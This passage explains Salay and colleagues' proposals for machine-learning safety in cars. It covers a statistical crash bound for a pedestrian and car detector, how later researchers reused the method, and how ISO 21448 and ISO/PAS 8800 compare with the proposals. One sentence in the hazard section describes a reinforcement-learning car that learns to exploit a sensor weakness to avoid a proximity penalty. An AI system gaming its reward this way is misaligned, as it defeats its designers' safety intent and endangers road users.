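Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames after rounding up. A tracker, which keeps a record of objects between frames, loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. The detector therefore has to miss the car in at least 5 + 9 = 14 frames before a crash is possible. Many patterns of 14 misses would be harmless, because a single detection can restore the track, but Salay and colleagues assume that all of them end in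 a crash.

They tested the detector on frames from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from around Karlsruhe, and separated ordinary scenes from crowded ones, with more than ten objects within 40 metres. For a miss rate m measured on N frames, the upper limit at 99% confidence is

p = m + 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N).

If misses are independent of one another, the chance of at least 14 in 55 frames is at most

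Σ C(55, l) · pˡ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to l = 55,

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames out of 55.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Bound on the chance of 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
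| Contribution to the misperception bound | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to a misperception bound of 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. For exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. At 40 km/h the car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.0022 of all states complete such an approach. With the crash rate set at 1, the final bound is 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per state. They leave out every other hazard and assume that the rest of the car works as designed.

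### How far the bound can be trusted

The calculations here are based on the paper's results but do not appear in the paper. At ten states a second, the upper bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in roughly 126 hours of driving. At a steady 40 km/h, that is about 320 crashes per million miles, well above the 89 in Bloomfield's sample claim, even though it covers only one hazard. The real rate could be far lower if the assumptions hold, but the bound is too high to support a claim that the car is safe.

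Although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, these scenes account for 89% of the misperception bound because the sample of crowded frames is small. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the bound for crowded scenes would fall from 2.06 × 10⁻³ to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the final bound would be almost nine times lower. A developer should therefore collect more crowded frames before trying to improve the detector.

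The small sample also makes the crowded figure less cautious than it looks. A miss rate of 0.045 in 67 frames means three missed frames, too few for the approximation behind the upper limit to work well. An exact binomial calculation puts the limit at about 0.15 instead of 0.110. This raises the chance of 14 misses to nearly 0.04 and makes the total misperception bound about sixteen times larger.

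A more serious weakness is the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues themselves doubt this for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector always missed one stopped car in 1,000, that alone would give a misperception rate of 10⁻³, ten times the paper's total bound, and the misses would come in unbroken runs, which are the most dangerous kind. The frame test would be unlikely to detect the problem, because such cars would add only about 0.001 to a measured miss rate of 0.052, well within the 0.015 margin for sampling error.

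Salay and colleagues suggest separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. A formula for unusual cars would still need evidence about how common they are. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 cars are missed every time, developers would have to test the detector on about 46,000 different cars without finding one that it always misses, and extra frames of the same cars would not count toward that total.

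### Later uses of the method

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the stopped-car case for a camera-based detector. Salay and colleagues had assumed that crowding would matter, but Salvi and colleagues used an algorithm to sort driving images into ten groups by weather, road type, time of day and image quality. The detector was unreliable in two of the groups, so they excluded those from the operational design domain and calculated a bound for the other eight.

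Salvi and colleagues obtained a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per state, about 2,300 times the original and equivalent to some 18 crashes an hour. They counted every missed frame as a crash, rather than requiring at least 14 misses in 55 frames. That requirement would not have helped, because at their miss rate of 0.23, 55 independent frames contain about 13 misses on average, and the chance of at least 14 is around 0.4. It lowers the bound only when the miss rate is already low. They left it to a safety expert to decide what limit is acceptable.

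Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, used similar reasoning in the opposite direction for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pai started from the acceptable chance of missing a sign, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, and derived the detector's allowable miss rate per image. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If misses are independent, a miss rate of up to 0.124 per image meets the target, and Pai set the requirement at 0.1.

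Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false because successive images from one camera are correlated. Pai argues that engineers may still use it to set requirements, but not to verify that a detector meets them. A detector could satisfy the limit of 0.1 per image by always finding nine signs in ten and never finding the tenth, and it would then fail at one sign in ten, 500 times the acceptable rate. To rule this out, engineers have to test the detector on image sequences from whole approaches and count the signs it fails to confirm.

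## How later standards and driving systems compare with the proposals

ISO was already working on part of the problem when Salay first wrote about it. Salay and colleagues cited the draft of ISO 21448 in 2017, so they did not originate the basic idea of SOTIF, that a system can cause harm without malfunctioning. ISO first planned the SOTIF text as Part 14 of ISO 26262, according to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, a trade article. The text's scope and complexity delayed the second edition of ISO 26262, and ISO eventually published the SOTIF text separately.

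### From the second edition to ISO/PAS 8800

The second edition of ISO 26262, published in December 2018, covers the same subject as the first. Its software volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. ISO confirmed this volume in 2024.

In January 2019 ISO published SOTIF as a 54-page publicly available specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). The full 181-page standard, ISO 21448 (2022), followed in June 2022 under the same title. It extends the specification to all levels of driving automation and adds a clause on what manufacturers must do once customers are using the function. Its Annex D.2 covers machine learning. In *AI and Functional Safety*, Simkin (2023) listed that annex as one of three automotive texts on AI, along with an annex to a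 specification for automated driving and the then-unpublished ISO/PAS 8800.

In September 2021, ISO presented the working group for ISO/PAS 8800 to GRVA, the United Nations forum on automated vehicles. ISO published the specification in December 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*.

ISO is now revising all three documents. It began work on a new Part 6 of ISO 26262 in October 2024 and started studying a working draft for ISO 21448 in July 2026. In October 2026 it registered the first two parts of a full ISO 8800 standard. Part 1 will define the terms, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for methods such as machine learning.

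### Hazards without a malfunction

The first edition of ISO 26262 defined a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". Salay and colleagues asked ISO to widen this definition because of how people behave in automated cars. A driver may overestimate an assistance system and stop watching the road. ISO 26262 already required engineers to mitigate foreseeable misuse, but Salay and colleagues thought this category might be too simple. A driver who has long relied on automation may lose driving skill and respond badly in an emergency without having misused the system.

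Salay and his co-authors did not ask for a wider definition of a hazard to cover every strange failure of a learned component. For example, a car trained by reinforcement learning might be penalised for driving too close to other vehicles, and could learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is. They traced this failure to a faulty reward function, so ISO 26262 already covered it.

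ISO made much of the requested change in ISO 21448, which uses the ISO 26262 definition of a hazard but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". The sources of hazards it lists include confusion, overload and inattention caused by a poorly designed interface. It also distinguishes two kinds of misuse. Direct misuse can itself trigger dangerous behaviour, for example when a driver switches on a motorway function in town. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or its results worse, for example when a driver who should be supervising falls asleep.

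These categories cover inattentive drivers better than drivers who have lost skill. ISO defines misuse as use the manufacturer did not intend, but an attentive driver who is out of practice is using the car as intended. The change also applies only to ISO 21448, while Part 6 of ISO 26262 still concerns malfunctions. Manufacturers therefore need both standards to cover the hazards that Salay and colleagues wanted a single standard to cover.

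ISO 21448 also recognises that a specification may be incomplete. It defines an "insufficiency of specification" as a specification that contributes to dangerous behaviour under certain conditions. For example, a car might be unable to handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the specification. Engineers have to look for such gaps and evaluate their effects, though they may not know about all of them. This is compatible with Salay's view that ISO should relax the demand for completeness where perception is involved. However, Salay and Czarnecki also wanted developers to specify as much as they could before training.

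### Methods, data and the assurance argument

Salay and colleagues wanted ISO to require methods by their intent and maturity, not by name. ISO moved further from named methods in ISO/PAS 8800. In the introduction, ISO says detailed requirements on the process or the product are not possible because AI has too many applications in cars and the technology is changing too fast. The document instead focuses on principles for the assurance argument that developers construct for each project. ISO uses this term for the central part of a safety case.

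A rule stated in terms of its intent would still require every developer to use some accepted technique for each purpose. A project-specific argument gives developers more freedom to decide which purposes matter and what evidence is enough. This suits a young technology, but it makes two companies' safety cases harder to compare and leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

Salay and Czarnecki had tried to keep the older approach. They wrote twelve new process requirements and reworded three existing ones, although they conceded that most good practice in machine learning was not yet settled or documented. Several of the topics they covered are also headings in ISO's August 2024 draft.

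| Salay and Czarnecki's requirement | Related heading in the ISO/PAS 8800 draft |
|---|---|
| Specify, collect and verify the data set | Dataset life cycle |
| Show that every input feature is causally related to the output | Verifying feature selection |
| Analyse how training handles inputs that change over time | Distributional shift and its mitigation |
| Use validation to choose settings such as network size | Hyperparameter tuning |
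| Analyse and quantify uncertainty in the data | Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification of AI models |

The second row concerns accidental patterns. For example, the average brightness of an image may correlate with the presence of pedestrians in one data set, but Salay and Czarnecki would not let a detector use that correlation. The headings show that ISO covers similar subjects, but they don't show that it imposes the same requirements. All the headings but the first come from an informative annex, which offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

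ISO matches the 2018 report most closely on data. It gives data its own clause, with a life cycle that runs from safety analysis through requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. The main additions to the report's proposals are safety analysis and maintenance. Maintenance matters because roads and vehicles change after developers have collected their images.

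ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on assurance arguments, and an annex gives an example. In the draft, this is a pattern for supervised learning that marks where developers justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. Another clause covers re-evaluating the argument while cars are on the road, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the model. Salay's safety case for perception, ISCaP, has the narrower purpose of connecting a detector's test scores to a bound on crashes. A manufacturer could use it for the quantitative part of an argument under ISO/PAS 8800.

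ISO did not adopt Salay and Czarnecki's limit on when to use machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to all AI methods and vehicle functions. One of ISO's examples is an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance. Under the 2018 proposal, the developers of such a unit would first have to show that its safety requirements needed machine learning.

### Software requirements and safety levels

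In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki observed that the SOTIF draft dealt with performance limits in hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle tests, but set no requirements for software development. ISO/PAS 8800 fills much of this gap. It covers how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, prepare its data, choose its architecture, test it and check the tools used to train it. Annex C compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning, and in the draft, one part of the annex adapts Part 6. But ISO says the document does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, so developers of a neural pedestrian detector still have to work out many of those details themselves.

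Salay and Czarnecki also wanted the ASIL to determine how rigorously developers build a learned component. ISO's introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 describes no such scale for AI. To address malfunctions, developers adapt the relevant clauses of ISO 26262, where requirements depend on the ASIL. To address insufficient performance, they extend ISO 21448. Under that standard, they set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, and then a validation target to show that the car meets it.

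A learned detector that misses a pedestrian even though its hardware and code run correctly belongs in the second group. Its developers would therefore base their safety argument mainly on a target for the car's behaviour, and an ASIL D rating would not by itself require them to use a set list of training methods. This differs substantially from the 2018 report, which relied on rigorous development.

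### Evidence of influence on ISO

The strongest link between Salay and the standards is that ISO 21448 lists *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Synthetic Data*, a 2019 workshop paper by Phan, Khan, Salay and Czarnecki, in its bibliography. ISO probably used the paper for Annex D.2, on machine learning, because the entry appears among works on uncertainty and interpretability in neural networks, just before those on communication between vehicles, the subject of Annex D.4. The citation shows that the committee knew some of the group's work on measuring uncertainty, but not that it took the wider definition of hazard, or any other change, from the analysis of ISO 26262.

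No direct evidence has emerged that Salay, Czarnecki or the DENSO engineers helped write ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800. ISO names the subcommittee that prepared both documents but not its members. Japan's standards body runs the secretariat, and three of Salay's co-authors worked for the Japanese company DENSO, but this does not show that any of them was a member.

In its proposal for ISO/PAS 8800, *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, ISO set out to close gaps in ISO 26262, harmonise annexes from two earlier road-vehicle documents and build on a general report about AI and functional safety. Salay had a similar aim of closing gaps, but ISO credits only other standards in the proposal, not academic papers.

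Earlier work from industry could explain much of the resemblance. Spanfelner and colleagues described the problem of incomplete specifications in 2012. Salay and Czarnecki cite a 2017 paper by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann on safety cases for machine learning in automated driving. Simon Burton later led the ISO working group that produced ISO/PAS 8800, so the group had a more direct source than Salay for its emphasis on assurance arguments.

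Salay's analysis reached engineers outside the university when he and his colleagues published a version through SAE International, the automotive engineering society, in April 2018. Later researchers adopted the group's methods, as Salvi and colleagues did with the stopped-car calculation. The group's influence on research is well documented, but its influence on ISO's requirements is only a possibility.

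### The advice against end-to-end learning

In end-to-end learning, developers train one model to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Salay and colleagues gave the example of a 2016 network by Bojarski and others at the chip maker Nvidia, which steered a car without separate components for finding lanes or planning a path. In the body of their 2017 paper, they recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such systems. In the conclusion, they went further and recommended that the standard allow machine learning only at the component level.

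Their main reason was that safety engineers understand a complex system through its parts. An assessor can study a lane detector and a path planner separately, and formal analysis can combine what engineers have proved about each. Developers of an end-to-end network do not assign a driving function to each layer, because the functions develop during training. Researchers might find a group of neurons that acts as a lane detector, but retraining could rearrange it.

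Salay and his colleagues also cited a theoretical result by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua that, in some cases, end-to-end training needs exponentially more data than training a system with programmed structure. They warned that a single large learned component can cause the same problems as a fully learned system. ISO 26262 limits the size of components, but an assessor may be unable to judge how complex an opaque component is.

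Supporters of end-to-end learning reply that separate components pass on only what their designers thought to include. If a detector reports a pedestrian only as a box and a speed, the planner cannot use the fact that the person is looking at a phone. A jointly trained system can keep such clues. However, this argument concerns driving performance and does not address how an assessor should check such a system.

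ISO did not adopt the restriction, but ISO/PAS 8800 includes an annex on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, which addresses the difficulty that Salay and colleagues raised. If the units emerge from training, developers would need to identify them again after each retraining.

Car makers and their suppliers have also moved towards end-to-end learning. In early 2024 Tesla said in the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that a single end-to-end network for city streets had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. In January 2026 Nvidia announced a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that combines an end-to-end network with separate, conventional driving software as a safeguard.

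Nvidia's arrangement resembles the "safety envelope" in Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report, in which a programmed component enforces the safety requirement and a learned one improves the driving within those limits. They intended the pattern for individual components, but it could also constrain a learned driver. Developers would then concentrate verification on the envelope. But the envelope would still have to recognise obstacles, and if developers train that part from examples, the missing specification becomes a problem again.

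Tesla relies more on results, and publishes how far its cars travel between crashes when driver assistance is in use. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, engineers infer a low failure rate from a careful process. Crash records capture failures that nobody predicted, but they accumulate slowly. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. After a major retraining, the earlier miles count only if the new model drives much like the old one. When a person supervises the system, the record measures the driver and the software together.

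### Whether the standards define safety too narrowly

Salay's criticism of the hazard definition is part of a broader dispute. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argue that industry standards focus on reducing risk from identified hazards and still assume a human supervisor. A car without a driver must also enforce its own operating limits and respect legal and ethical constraints. On this view, a car that regularly breaks traffic laws may be unsafe even if its crash rate is low. Salay and colleagues considered a car that breaks laws to arrive sooner, but treated this as a fault in the reward function that ISO 26262 could already handle.

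ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts", and it allows qualitative acceptance criteria as well as numerical ones. A manufacturer could therefore make compliance with traffic law a condition of acceptable safety.

ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, regardless of who bears the harm. If an automated fleet halved deaths among car occupants but caused a smaller rise in deaths among pedestrians, total risk would fall. The manufacturer would need a separate criterion for pedestrians to detect that rise, and ISO's definition doesn't specify whose moral concepts should determine whether to set one.
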